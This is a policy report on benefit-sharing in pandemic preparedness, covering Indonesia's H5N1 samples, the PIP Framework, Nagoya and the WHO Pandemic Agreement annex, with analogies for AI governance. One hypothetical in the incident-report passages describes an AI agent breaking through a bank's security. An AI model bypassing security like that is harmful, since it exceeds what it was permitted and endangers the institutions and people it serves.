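The first attempts to end the dispute failed. In March 2007 Indonesia reached an interim agreement with WHO to resume sharing. Health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries then issued a declaration calling for better access to vaccines, according to Malaysiakini's *Furthering the common good*. The United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine.

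In May the World Health Assembly passed a resolution after last-minute bargaining. It recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources and asked WHO to organise talks on virus sharing and access to vaccines. Indonesia had therefore linked virus sharing to vaccine access, but it had not yet obtained any vaccine.

In early 2008, Indonesia decided to send some samples to a WHO laboratory, according to a case study by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, but it did not resume routine sharing. After the American health secretary suggested that Indonesia was seeking money, an adviser to Supari denied it. He told reporters that Indonesia wanted a system that gave developing countries affordable vaccines, perhaps with a revolving fund paid for by drug companies (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia denies seeking payment for virus samples*, 2008).

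The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened Indonesia's case. Mexico shared its samples promptly, as WHO wanted, but got no better access to vaccines in return. Rich countries had already reserved most of the supply, and Australia made its main manufacturer fill domestic orders before exporting to the United States. WHO delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly in 2010, after the worst had passed.

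Governments agreed on the PIP Framework in April 2011, four years after the first resolution, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011) commits them to sharing viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". The provision that countries "should" send viruses quickly, "as feasible", is weaker than a duty.

Indonesia's refusal to share samples deserves credit for starting this negotiation. Experts already knew that poor countries would lack vaccine, but governments had done little about it. The 2009 pandemic probably did as much as the refusal to bring the negotiation to a conclusion. Indonesia was also lucky that H5N1 did not cause a pandemic while the country was withholding samples. If it had, few people would now cite the episode as a success for developing countries.

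### How the PIP Framework works

Suppose a hospital in Hanoi treats a patient with a new bird flu. When Vietnam's national laboratory sends a sample to a WHO centre of its choice, Vietnam consents to later transfers on the Framework's terms. An online system records where the material goes (People's Health Movement, 2018).

There are two standard material transfer agreements. The first covers laboratories inside the WHO network, which agree not to seek patents on the material. The second is a contract between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives it. In the version that WHO published in 2011, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to accept at least two of these six commitments:

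- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced
- reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or through WHO

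The vaccine percentages can range from 5% to 20%. In theory, a company could choose the two kinds of licence and promise no doses. Makers of other products, such as tests, accept one commitment from a similar list. A university only has to consider contributing. Recipients can pass the virus on only to others who have signed, and disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration.

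Companies could originally avoid the second contract by paying another laboratory to work with the virus for them. Governments closed this gap in 2019 by extending the contract to some indirect uses (WHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2022).

The manufacturers' yearly payments, called the Partnership Contribution, are supposed to cover half of the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million for 2010, so the companies' share is about $28 million a year. They divide it largely according to their sales of influenza products. WHO keeps up to a tenth to run the system, spends most of the rest on helping countries prepare for a pandemic, and saves some for when one occurs.

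### Results after 15 years

By 2026 the Framework had produced the following, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*:

| Benefit | Total |
|---|---|
| Money collected from companies | $350 million |
| Contracts signed with recipients of viruses | More than 100 |
| Share of future pandemic vaccine production secured | About 11% |
| Antiviral treatment courses secured | Up to 5 million |
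| Diagnostic kits secured | 250,000 |
| Countries supported | 86 |

Companies have paid $350 million, most of the roughly $390 million that the formula required from 2012 to 2025 at $28 million a year. But even if WHO had spent all of it in the 86 countries, each would have received less than $300,000 a year. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, acknowledges that the money is limited and only adds to other funding.

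Still, WHO reports that 35 African countries now monitor influenza at selected clinics, largely thanks to this money, and that 33 send virus data to its global database. Better monitoring also helps the rest of the world, so companies and rich governments have received something in return for their money.

Nobody knows whether the vaccine will arrive, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. COVID-19 did not count, since it is caused by a different virus. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO's 11% would be 440 million. If each person needed two doses, that would be enough for 220 million people, while Africa alone has about 1.5 billion.

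A manufacturer's host government may also stop doses from leaving the country. India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 when its own outbreak grew worse, although the international vaccine-sharing programme was relying on an Indian manufacturer. The PIP contracts do not bind the governments that could block exports. Arbitration would not help much either, because a ruling two years later would come too late for anyone who needed the vaccine at the time.

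Drug companies also have doubts about the model. Their international federation told governments in July 2023 that it was "unfit" as a reference for wider pandemic rules (IFPMA, 2023). In November 2026 the federation demanded an audit of WHO's influenza programme (International Health Policies, *IHP News 907*, 2026). Companies are entitled to ask how WHO spends their money, and an audit might help show what it has achieved. But the demand came while governments were negotiating a larger system that would cost the industry more, so it may also be meant to put pressure on WHO.

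### The Nagoya Protocol and the problem of sequences

A second agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, strengthened the legal side of Indonesia's argument. Governments adopted it as a supplement to the biodiversity convention in October 2010, and it took effect in 2014. Until then, a country could require consent under its own law but had little hope of enforcing that law abroad. The protocol requires other parties to take measures so that companies and laboratories on their territory use only genetic resources obtained lawfully. A British laboratory therefore has to take Indonesian law into account, but the treaty does not require this of an American one because the United States has not joined.

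The Nagoya Protocol also directs parties to consider health emergencies when they write their laws, including the need for quick access to both genetic resources and affordable treatments. This would make little sense if pathogens were outside the treaty, so it partly answers Fidler's objection. But each country can set its own terms. A laboratory that needs samples from thirty countries may face thirty sets of rules, which is much slower than using one standard contract. WHO has reported delays in sharing seasonal influenza viruses for this reason.

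Neither agreement deals well with sequence information. The PIP Framework defines sequences separately from biological materials, so a company that works only from a published sequence does not have to sign the contract. In 2013 Chinese scientists published sequences of a new bird flu, H7N9, and researchers in the United States built a vaccine virus from them within about a week. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the first sequence appearing online in January 2020.

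Laboratories still need physical samples to check that a vaccine works, and they can't sequence a virus without one. So a country can at first withhold both the sample and the sequence. Once it publishes the sequence, it loses much of its bargaining power. It can also lose that power without publishing, if a traveller carries the virus to a country that does publish the sequence. One response is the biodiversity convention's Cali Fund, which seeks voluntary payments from companies that profit from sequence data.

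*Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) treats control of this information as the central design problem in the current pandemic talks. Developing countries are again making access conditional, this time on binding contracts with drug companies. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the September 2026 round discussed such contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). One delegate told Ramakrishnan that they could not accept a duty to share samples or sequences while rich countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

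Countries find it difficult to hold out together when a rich government can make each of them a separate offer. In late 2025 Zimbabwe rejected American health aid because the terms required it to share pathogen data without guaranteed access to any resulting medicines, Health Policy Watch reports. A poorer or more desperate government might have accepted, and one acceptance may be enough to give the United States the data it wants if the same virus is circulating in both countries.

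### What southern Africa got for sharing Omicron

Sharing can also harm the countries that do it, as southern African countries found in November 2021. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, published its sequences and alerted WHO within days. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain was already restricting travel from southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States soon did the same.

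South Africa's government said the travel bans amounted to punishing it for good science. The bans did little to keep Omicron out, since Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. They also hurt tourism during the summer season, and South African scientists warned that cancelled flights were delaying chemicals needed for more sequencing.

The governments that imposed travel bans over Omicron wanted time to prepare and probably did not mean to punish anyone. But a health minister deciding whether to report the next variant will remember the bans. They give governments a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to obtaining vaccines, so a benefit-sharing contract would not remove it. Governments would also need some assurance that other countries will not close their borders without good evidence, or will compensate them if they do.

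### What could developing countries withhold in AI?

Similar leverage might exist outside influenza. In *Developing Countries, Donor Leverage, and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines*, Chang asked whether volunteers in medical trials could use it. One can ask the same about countries that supply what AI companies need, though the comparison below is this report's inference, not Chang's.

Indonesia's samples were hard to replace because the virus kept changing and the worst human outbreak was in Indonesia. They were also easy to control, because nobody could copy a sample without first having one. Few assets in AI are both hard to replace and easy to control.

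| Asset | Who holds it | Could countries withhold it together? | How easily could others replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and languages | Speakers, publishers, broadcasters, public agencies | Only data not yet released | Hard for rare languages and medical records |
| Data labour | Workers and contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines | Unlikely, since countries compete for the work | Easily |
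| Minerals | A few mining countries, with China dominating much of the refining | Yes, for some minerals | Slowly, by opening mines and refineries |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Countries with spare power and land | Unlikely, since countries compete for investment | Fairly easily |
| Markets | Governments of large or growing markets | Possibly, through regional blocs | Hard in the long run, but many markets bring in little now |
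| UN votes | Every member state | Yes | Not at the UN, though states can negotiate elsewhere |
| Incident reports | Hospitals, banks and agencies where AI fails | Yes, but at great risk | Partly, from developers' own records |

Data and languages have the same weakness as virus sequences. Developers have already copied most of what is online, and no government can take it back. New material, such as recorded conversations in Hausa or scans from Indian hospitals, is a better asset. African researchers have drafted a licence called NOODL that gives users in developing countries easier terms and expects others to share benefits. If public broadcasters and universities across West Africa used one such licence, a company could not avoid its terms by going to another country for the same language. The people who made the recordings should also have a say, since a ministry may bargain away data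 it did not create.

Data labour means sorting images, rating chatbot answers and similar work. Workers have reason to organise for better pay, but they have little power over how safely companies build AI. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Companies can also use AI models for some of the work, and they increasingly pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to do the difficult parts.

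Minerals can give a government real power, as China has shown. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, and within weeks the United States agreed to a trade truce in which both sides suspended some restrictions. African countries have less power because they mostly export minerals for others to refine. The Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled that year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a boycott over AI would harm car makers long before it affected AI developers.

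**Energy and sites** are easier to replace, because a data centre can serve users in another country. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres in 2019, and many developers built in neighbouring Malaysia instead. A host country gains some power once a data centre is built, because the owner cannot move it. But investors would see new demands at that stage as a broken promise, so the country would do better to write safety and reporting terms into the original permit.

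Markets could matter more as incomes rise. Nigeria fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million in 2024 over its treatment of users' data and its conduct in the market. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but it stayed. A common African rule would be harder to ignore than a Nigerian one. However, a boycott would first hurt the people who lost the service, and most southern governments are asking for more access to AI, so a company that knows this will doubt any threat of a boycott.

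Developing countries already know how to pool their UN votes, and they can use them to choose where talks take place. In November 2023 the African Group asked the General Assembly to begin work on a UN tax convention, because rich countries had dominated earlier tax talks elsewhere. It won the committee vote by 125 to 48, with most rich countries against. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. A similar majority could start talks on an AI treaty, but it could not make the countries with frontier developers attend.

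Incident reports are the closest thing in AI to Indonesia's virus samples. Suppose a bank in Accra finds that an AI agent has bypassed its security in a new way. Other banks and the agent's developer would want the details. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to work out what happened from its own records. But if the agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model, the developer has no such records, and the bank's report may be the only good evidence.

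Withholding that report would give Ghana some bargaining power but could leave a bank in Nairobi open to the same attack, so it is a poor threat for a group of developing countries to make. They would do better to settle the terms before an incident. Members could promise to report quickly, and in return developers would explain the cause, send them any fix at once and help repair the damage. South Africa faced travel bans after reporting Omicron, so members should also ask for a promise that companies will not cut off a whole country's users just because it was the first to report a problem.

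## The benefit-sharing bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

Indonesia bargained over viruses that were already killing people. During COVID-19, developing countries mostly depended on promises from others. In the pandemic treaty talks, they tried to settle the terms before the next emergency, so that vaccine makers would already be obliged to supply them with doses when it came.

### Who got COVID-19 vaccines

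Rich countries vaccinated most of their people in 2021, while the poorest countries had hardly started. These are approximate shares of the population with at least one dose:

| Date | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | About 50% | About 1% |
| End of 2021 | About 75% | Under 10% |
| End of 2022 | About 80% | About 25% |

COVAX, an international programme to buy and share out vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich governments had signed contracts with manufacturers earlier and with more money, and some had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. India's halt on exports then cut off COVAX's main supplier for about eight months.

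Having a vaccine factory did not guarantee access either. In mid-2021 a plant in South Africa was bottling Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and the company shipped millions of those doses to Europe while most South Africans were still waiting for one. Under its contract with the company, the South African government could not restrict exports.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

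Short supply was one problem among several. By November 2021 South Africa was asking manufacturers to delay deliveries because too few people were coming forward for its doses. Donors also sent vaccine that was about to expire, and poor countries turned away more than 100 million doses in December alone, mostly for that reason. A guaranteed share of production would have made deliveries earlier and easier to plan for, but clinics would still have needed refrigerators and nurses.

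India and South Africa had tried another route in October 2020, when they asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. More than 100 countries supported them, but the European Union, Switzerland and Britain resisted. The decision ministers reached in June 2022 was much narrower. It let developing countries override vaccine patents and export the resulting vaccines more easily, but it left out treatments, tests and the trade secrets that a factory needs to copy a complicated vaccine. It also came after the worst shortage had ended, and governments do not seem to have used it.

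Few governments now dispute the complaint about unequal access. A United Nations (2026) draft declaration for a September meeting of heads of state repeated this concern, which governments had already expressed in the Pandemic Agreement.

### What each side wanted from the treaty

The African Group and the Group for Equity wanted the treaty to guarantee them a share of vaccines, treatments and tests. They also wanted companies to share technology with manufacturers in developing countries, even when this was inconvenient for the companies. Finally, they wanted money for the laboratories and disease monitoring that the treaty would require of their members.

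The European Union prioritized prevention, such as monitoring diseases that could pass from animals to people. African governments did not object in principle, but they feared having to pay for new duties that mainly protected others. The EU and other governments with large drug industries resisted compulsory technology transfer because they thought companies would invest less in new products if they might have to hand over the results.

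The early drafts were more specific about sharing pathogens than about sharing benefits. After seven rounds of talks, Nirmalya Syam observed in a brief listed on South Centre's *Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)* page that the text already contained specific duties to share pathogens and sequences quickly, the main thing developed countries wanted.

The final text gave developing countries figures for the share of production that WHO would receive, and a promise that legally binding contracts would secure it. Producer countries kept technology transfer voluntary. Transfer is to be "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so a company can still refuse.

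Companies can also decline to join the system. The figures apply only to a "participating manufacturer", meaning one that has signed a contract with WHO. Much of the argument since then has been about how to get companies to sign.

No country voted against the Agreement in May 2025. Slovakia, whose prime minister had criticised the text, demanded a vote in committee instead of the usual consensus, and abstained along with Italy, Poland, Russia, Iran, Egypt and five others. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The 124 votes in favour showed broad support, but the treaty's most expensive provisions were still unfinished.

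### What a vaccine maker would owe

Suppose a company that has signed a contract makes 500 million doses during a pandemic emergency. Under Article 12 they would be divided roughly like this:

| Share of production | Doses | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 50 million or more | Donated to WHO |
| The rest of the 20% target | Up to 50 million | Reserved for WHO at affordable prices |
| The remaining 80% | 400 million | Sold as the company chooses |

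WHO would receive its share as the factory produced it. If the company made 40 million doses in the first month, WHO could expect about 8 million that month, including at least 4 million free. This is the main improvement on the COVID-19 response, when donors usually gave away what they had left after vaccinating their own people. WHO would distribute the doses according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

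A contribution of 100 million doses from one company would protect only 50 million people at two doses each, slightly fewer than live in Kenya. But manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and 20% of that would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

That comparison assumes that every manufacturer signs, including the Chinese companies that made close to half of the total, and that each one meets the 20% target. But the only fixed minimum is the 10% donation. The rest comes "with flexibility" for each manufacturer's nature and capacity.

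The text does not define an affordable price. AstraZeneca sold its COVID-19 vaccine for roughly $3 a dose, while Moderna charged some governments about $25. At those prices, the 50 million reserved doses in the example would cost WHO $150 million or $1.25 billion. WHO would need the money early in a pandemic, when donors are spending heavily at home.

### When a company has to sign

Article 12 puts rapid sharing of pathogens and rapid sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Everyone in the annex talks accepts this phrase, but they disagree about what it requires when a company first asks for a virus.

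Suppose a laboratory in Uganda finds a dangerous new virus and a Swiss vaccine maker wants a sample. Governments have considered three ways of handling the request, according to WHO's *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary of talks held in June and July:

1. The company signs a full benefit-sharing contract with WHO before it gets the virus.
2. It gets the virus after making a firm commitment to sign a contract later.
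3. It gets the virus with a notice that WHO expects it to sign.

Most developing countries want the first option. A company may need Uganda's sample badly in the first week and not at all by the tenth, when laboratories elsewhere have their own. If the company has not signed by then, WHO can only ask it to share benefits voluntarily. The second option would work only if somebody could enforce the company's promise, and the third depends almost entirely on goodwill.

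In December 2025, developing countries set out their terms in three standard contracts, as Shashikant and de Vito (2025) report in *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement*. The African Group and the Group for Equity, together with Egypt, Libya, Somalia and Sudan, presented the contracts on behalf of more than 80 countries with about three-quarters of the world's population. Signing would be voluntary, but companies that refused would not get the materials. Uganda's delegate, citing the country's experience of Ebola, Marburg and mpox, called predictable benefits "a matter of life or death".

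The coalition wanted to finish these contracts with the annex rather than leave them to the first meeting of the treaty's parties, partly so that parliaments would know what they were ratifying. The annex talks were also the last point at which developing countries could make their agreement depend on the details.

The next month, the officials running the talks produced a draft that took the opposite approach. The South Centre complained that the draft put a binding duty on governments to share pathogens but did not require them to make manufacturers sign contracts or to enforce those contracts. If sharing benefits was voluntary, it argued, sharing pathogens should be too. Making both voluntary would be fair, but it would leave the world with much the same arrangements as in 2020.

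Governments also disagree about how soon the duty to share should begin. Developed countries in particular want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, Ramakrishnan reports. Others want to assess the risk first, because scientists might find a virus in a remote bat cave where it threatens nobody. The European Union worries that a government could use such an assessment as an excuse not to report a pathogen. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short deadline for the assessment might address both.

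### Positions in the annex talks

Governments began negotiating the text in November 2025. Developing countries have been unusually consistent since then, even though they speak through several overlapping groups:

| Group | Main position |
|---|---|
| African Group | Benefit duties begin with access; all database users register; compulsory non-exclusive licences |
| Group for Equity | Binding contracts for all users; support for local production; every part of the system starts at once |
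| Eastern Mediterranean countries | Standard contracts; technology transfer between emergencies as well as during them |
| South-East Asian countries | Binding contracts in return for rapid sharing |
| Caribbean states | Standard contracts that benefit countries of every size |
| European Union | Rules that attract companies and protect research |
| Australia, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | Caution about tracing rules that could influence researchers' decisions |
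| Drug companies | Flexibility on the 20%; fewer tracing requirements |

Most of these positions come from meeting reports by Third World Network, which openly supports the developing countries, but the groups' opening statements were public. The longest set is in the network's *PABS talks begin, “equal footing” & legal certainty to deliver equity stressed* (2025).

In that first round, India asked for a legally binding duty on developers and manufacturers to share benefits, written into standard contracts, even though Indian companies would be among those bound by it. This is some evidence that the bloc can stay united when the duties fall on its own members' companies, though India did not have to name a percentage.

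In July 2026 the African Group asked for more than vaccines. Its six priorities included compulsory licences for other manufacturers and payments beyond simple access fees (Ramakrishnan and Rodrigues, 2026, *Developing countries insist PABS must uphold Article 12 and ABS principles*). Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said the system should help developing countries build their own production. Unlike a donation, a factory could supply its region in more than one emergency, provided it has orders to keep it open in between.

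By July, governments had begun to converge on a compulsory payment for access and a menu of further contributions, which might include a percentage of a company's revenue. Some delegations wanted the revenue payment to be compulsory too. Because it would rise and fall with revenue, it should be easier for small firms to bear than a large upfront fee.

### Registration and databases

Companies can often work from a genetic sequence alone, so the two sides also have to decide who may access the data and on what terms.

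Governments are open to making users accept terms online before they download a genetic sequence, but they disagree on whether those terms should include only basic rules of use or also a commitment to share benefits.

They also disagree on whether users should have to identify themselves. Developing countries say WHO cannot enforce a promise against users it cannot identify. Their opponents see registration as a barrier to research and to connecting databases. A possible alternative is to give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it. That would show where the data came from but not, by itself, who had read it.

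Experience with COVID-19 suggests that registration is not a serious obstacle. Scientists shared millions of coronavirus sequences through GISAID, a database whose users must identify themselves and accept its terms. But some researchers have accused GISAID of cutting off their access without good reason, so an organisation that controls registration needs clear rules and an appeals process.

Registration also has a safety purpose. The December coalition told negotiators that AI was making DNA sequences easier to design and so increasing the danger from engineered pathogens. A record of who had downloaded the genome of a dangerous virus could help investigators later, but it would do little about the many genomes already available without registration.

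Universities complicate any rule that treats companies and researchers differently. Oxford University was a non-commercial user when it designed its COVID-19 vaccine, then licensed the vaccine to AstraZeneca, which sold it around the world. If Oxford had accepted only the light terms for researchers, a badly written system might have got nothing from AstraZeneca. To prevent this, the obligation to share benefits would have to pass to whoever later makes the product.

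### The federated and hybrid models

In July 2026 the African Group and the European Union each proposed a complete system. Buder (2026) compares the two proposals most clearly in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

| Question | African Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where do samples and data stay? | With national and regional institutions in the countries that supply them | In a mixture of existing laboratories and databases |
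| How do users get data? | By accepting the terms of the national or regional institution | By several routes, including open databases |
| When must companies commit? | Before access | Later for some users, depending on what they do with the material |
| What does it protect best? | The supplying country's control | Speed and wide participation |

The models have more in common than is apparent from the public argument. Both have a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, permanent identifiers for samples and legally binding contracts. Cullinan reports that the European Union opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. This is compatible with Buder's account, because the EU accepts that some companies should sign contracts but objects to making everybody sign the same one at the start.

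The federated model would give African laboratories a larger role. Namibia told the July meeting that they should be partners in science, not just places where others collect samples. But the model would work only if each institution answered requests quickly and kept its computers online. If one country's data centre failed during an outbreak, researchers everywhere would have to wait. A backup copy in another African country could reduce this risk without moving the data to Europe.

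The hybrid model is easier to start because much of it already exists. Its weakness is the open route, which lets companies download sequences anonymously. A company that can do this has little reason to use the other route, where it must promise vaccines, unless it wants something that only that route offers.

### The missed deadline

The last round of talks before the May 2026 deadline began in late March, ran out of time and resumed on 27 April. On 1 May, governments agreed to ask for an extension (WHO, 2026). Buder notes that when the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, it also told the working group to develop legally binding contracts, which makes it harder for any government to argue for purely voluntary benefits.

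Even the meaning of "binding" is uncertain. In the July summary, WHO's secretariat said it might refer to consequences within WHO's own system rather than to a contract that a national court would enforce. WHO could perhaps suspend a company's access to new samples. That would matter to a company that expected to need more samples, but much less to one that already had a vaccine and more customers than it could supply.

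The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and governments plan further rounds in January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

Officials who want a quick result have a good practical argument. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who became co-chair in November, warned earlier in the autumn that long talks lose the diplomats and health experts who understood them from the start. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that she thought a less ambitious agreement was better than none because governments could build on it later.

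Developing countries have reason to doubt that governments would improve a weak agreement later. Once developing countries have accepted a duty to share pathogens, the other side has less reason to reopen the subject. Third World Network (2026) also answered the urgency argument by saying that companies using pathogens without contracts left the world less prepared too.

### The argument over a "transactional approach"

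The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the annex was holding the whole Agreement hostage and that ideology was driving the dispute. He called the demand for contracts before access a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to produce good results (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

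Indonesia replied a week later, on behalf of the Group for Equity, that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. This is a fair reply, since vaccine makers would not build a production line for a government that only promised to discuss payment afterwards, and rich countries also wanted contracts when they ordered COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

Zampetti's wording was poor, but the European position has a serious argument behind it. In the first days of an outbreak, nobody knows which laboratory will have the useful idea. In January 2020, a university hospital in Berlin designed one of the first tests for the new coronavirus within days, and WHO shared the method with other countries. If each laboratory's lawyers had needed to approve a contract about products that did not yet exist, some laboratories would have started late and others might have worked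 on something else. People in poor countries would also have suffered from that delay.

Companies may also refuse to sign. If manufacturers with half of the world's production sign for 20% each, WHO gets 10% of the total, which is less than it would get if every manufacturer signed for 12%. The drug companies' federation has an interest in making this threat sound credible, but small biotechnology firms may have real difficulty signing. A firm with one experimental product and no income cannot easily tell investors that it has already promised away part of its production.

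The argument for signing before an emergency is that people agree more readily to share when they do not yet know they will be short. By October 2021 rich countries had delivered about 14% of the 1.8 billion vaccine doses they had promised to donate, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. Most of the ministers who made those promises probably meant them. But a minister whose own country's hospitals are full will find it very hard to send vaccine abroad, and a company will find it hard to refuse the government of the country where its factory is.

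A contract is therefore better than a promise, but COVAX had contracts with manufacturers during COVID-19 and still waited months for many of its doses. Contracts for the next pandemic would need to specify whose orders a company fills first when production falls behind. They would also need the support of the governments that can stop exports, most of which are now resisting strict terms.

The case for early commitment seems stronger, provided the commitment applies to companies making products and not to every scientist who reads a sequence. A workable compromise would be to have all users register and accept one short condition, that anyone who later sells a product made with the material will sign the standard contract. Researchers could start at once, and the governments that approve or buy the product would have to check that its maker had signed.

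### Enforcing benefits when products go on sale

James Love, director of the access-to-medicines group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks access to pathogens is the wrong thing to bargain with. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he points out that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that proving which sequence it used may be technically impractical. He would attach the duty to share benefits to the approval and sale of vaccines, treatments and tests, where governments have more power over companies.

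One advantage of Love's proposal is that a company cannot hide vaccine sales to a buyer such as the German health service as it can hide which file it downloaded. Another is that every maker of a pandemic vaccine would face the same duty, so none would gain by avoiding WHO's system, and scientists could share data freely.

This approach is difficult because the most important regulators and customers belong to rich governments. African countries can decide whether to share a virus, but they cannot make the European Union attach a condition to its drug approvals. If they gave up control over access in return for a promise that the EU would attach one, they would again be depending on someone else to act in an emergency.

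Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean countries, gave another answer in November. It said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company that plans to sell a product for years may well pay for legal certainty, but it would pay less in a pandemic, when speed matters most and few governments would sue the maker of a vaccine they needed.

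The two methods could work together. Countries would share pathogens under the common terms, and governments that approve or buy a product would require its maker to have signed. WHO's July summary mentions incentives linked to public purchasing, so the idea is already part of the talks.

### Outbreaks that do not become pandemics

Many of the countries asking for guarantees are more likely to face a severe regional outbreak than to be where the next pandemic begins. Sassmannshausen and Cullinan mentioned in September that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was the fastest in the world. That outbreak shows why the trigger for benefits matters, although they did not link it to any dispute over samples or medicines, and it is not a test of a system that does not exist yet.

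Article 12's 20% target applies in a pandemic emergency. Ebola spreads mainly through close contact with body fluids, so an outbreak can kill many people in one region without threatening to become a pandemic. WHO has a lower level of alert, the public health emergency of international concern, which it has used for Ebola. The Agreement says the annex will also provide for benefits at that level, but gives no percentage.

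By July most delegations supported a minimum share of production for these lesser emergencies, but they had not chosen the figure, and few wanted the same percentage for every event. Some flexibility makes sense, because a small outbreak might need every dose of a rare vaccine, while 5% of a mass-produced test could be more than enough.

Some developed countries, however, wanted access to pathogens that might cause a serious epidemic but would not commit to providing benefits before a pandemic, one delegate told Ramakrishnan. Congo would then share its virus during its own emergency but be guaranteed benefits only once there was a pandemic. A better rule would give a country some benefit whenever a pathogen is dangerous enough that the country has to share it.

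### The lesson for an AI agreement

Any lesson for AI governance from the pandemic talks is an inference, because the negotiators were not addressing AI. The most useful lesson is about what happens when governments agree on the main duties first and leave benefit-sharing to an annex.

The Cartagena Protocol on biosafety took effect before there were any rules on liability, so exporters had little reason to agree to them quickly, and developing countries waited until 2018 for a weaker version of what they had wanted. Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have finished the benefit-sharing annex. This has protected developing countries from taking on duties without getting benefits, but it has also delayed the rest of the Agreement, including the parts on prevention that hardly anyone still disputes.

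An AI agreement could run into either problem. Suppose it required every member to report serious AI incidents and act against dangerous models, but left support for poorer members to an annex. If the duties began first, a poorer member such as Kenya would already be reporting incidents when talks on support opened, and would have little left to bargain with. If the duties had to wait for the annex, a government that disliked the safety rules could delay them for years by arguing about support. AI companies have released several generations of models since talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex began in July 2025, so a similar delay could leave the AI rules out of date before they took effect.

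A default in the main text would avoid much of this. It could set a modest level of support that starts on the same day as the duties and continues until governments agree on something better. Under the Pandemic Agreement, for instance, governments could have let WHO offer a simple contract for the 10% donation while they argued about databases. Producer countries might then be happy to keep the default forever, so it would have to be acceptable to developing countries even if it were never replaced.

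Some duties, such as warning other banks about an AI agent that is breaking into them, should not wait for a bargain. But when a duty mainly burdens one side and benefits the other, developing countries should ask for the same agreement to state what they will get in return, with a figure and a starting date. They would have to ask before signing, and they would have less leverage than in the pandemic talks, because AI companies do not need their signatures in the way that vaccine makers need their virus samples.

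## Sharing the benefits of AI

If developing countries ask for a figure and a starting date, they first have to decide what the figure should measure. In the pandemic talks they could count vaccine doses. AI has no such unit, and what companies and governments could share varies widely in value and risk.

### What could be shared

| What is shared | Who gives it | Who receives it | How the recipient can check delivery | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
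|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI companies or their home governments | Governments, through a common fund | Published accounts | Very little |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, governments with data centres | Universities, public agencies, local companies | Logs of hours used, by type of chip | Little in small amounts; more in large ones |
| Supervised access to a model | The developer | Hospitals, schools, ministries, businesses | Comparing price, speed and model version with what other customers get | Some, but the developer can watch for misuse and stop it |
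| Downloadable weights | The developer | Anyone | Downloading and running the model | Yes, if the model is capable enough, and permanently |
| Safety tools and evaluations | Developers, AI safety institutes | Regulators and researchers | Trying them on a model whose behaviour is known | Little, apart from some tests on weapons |
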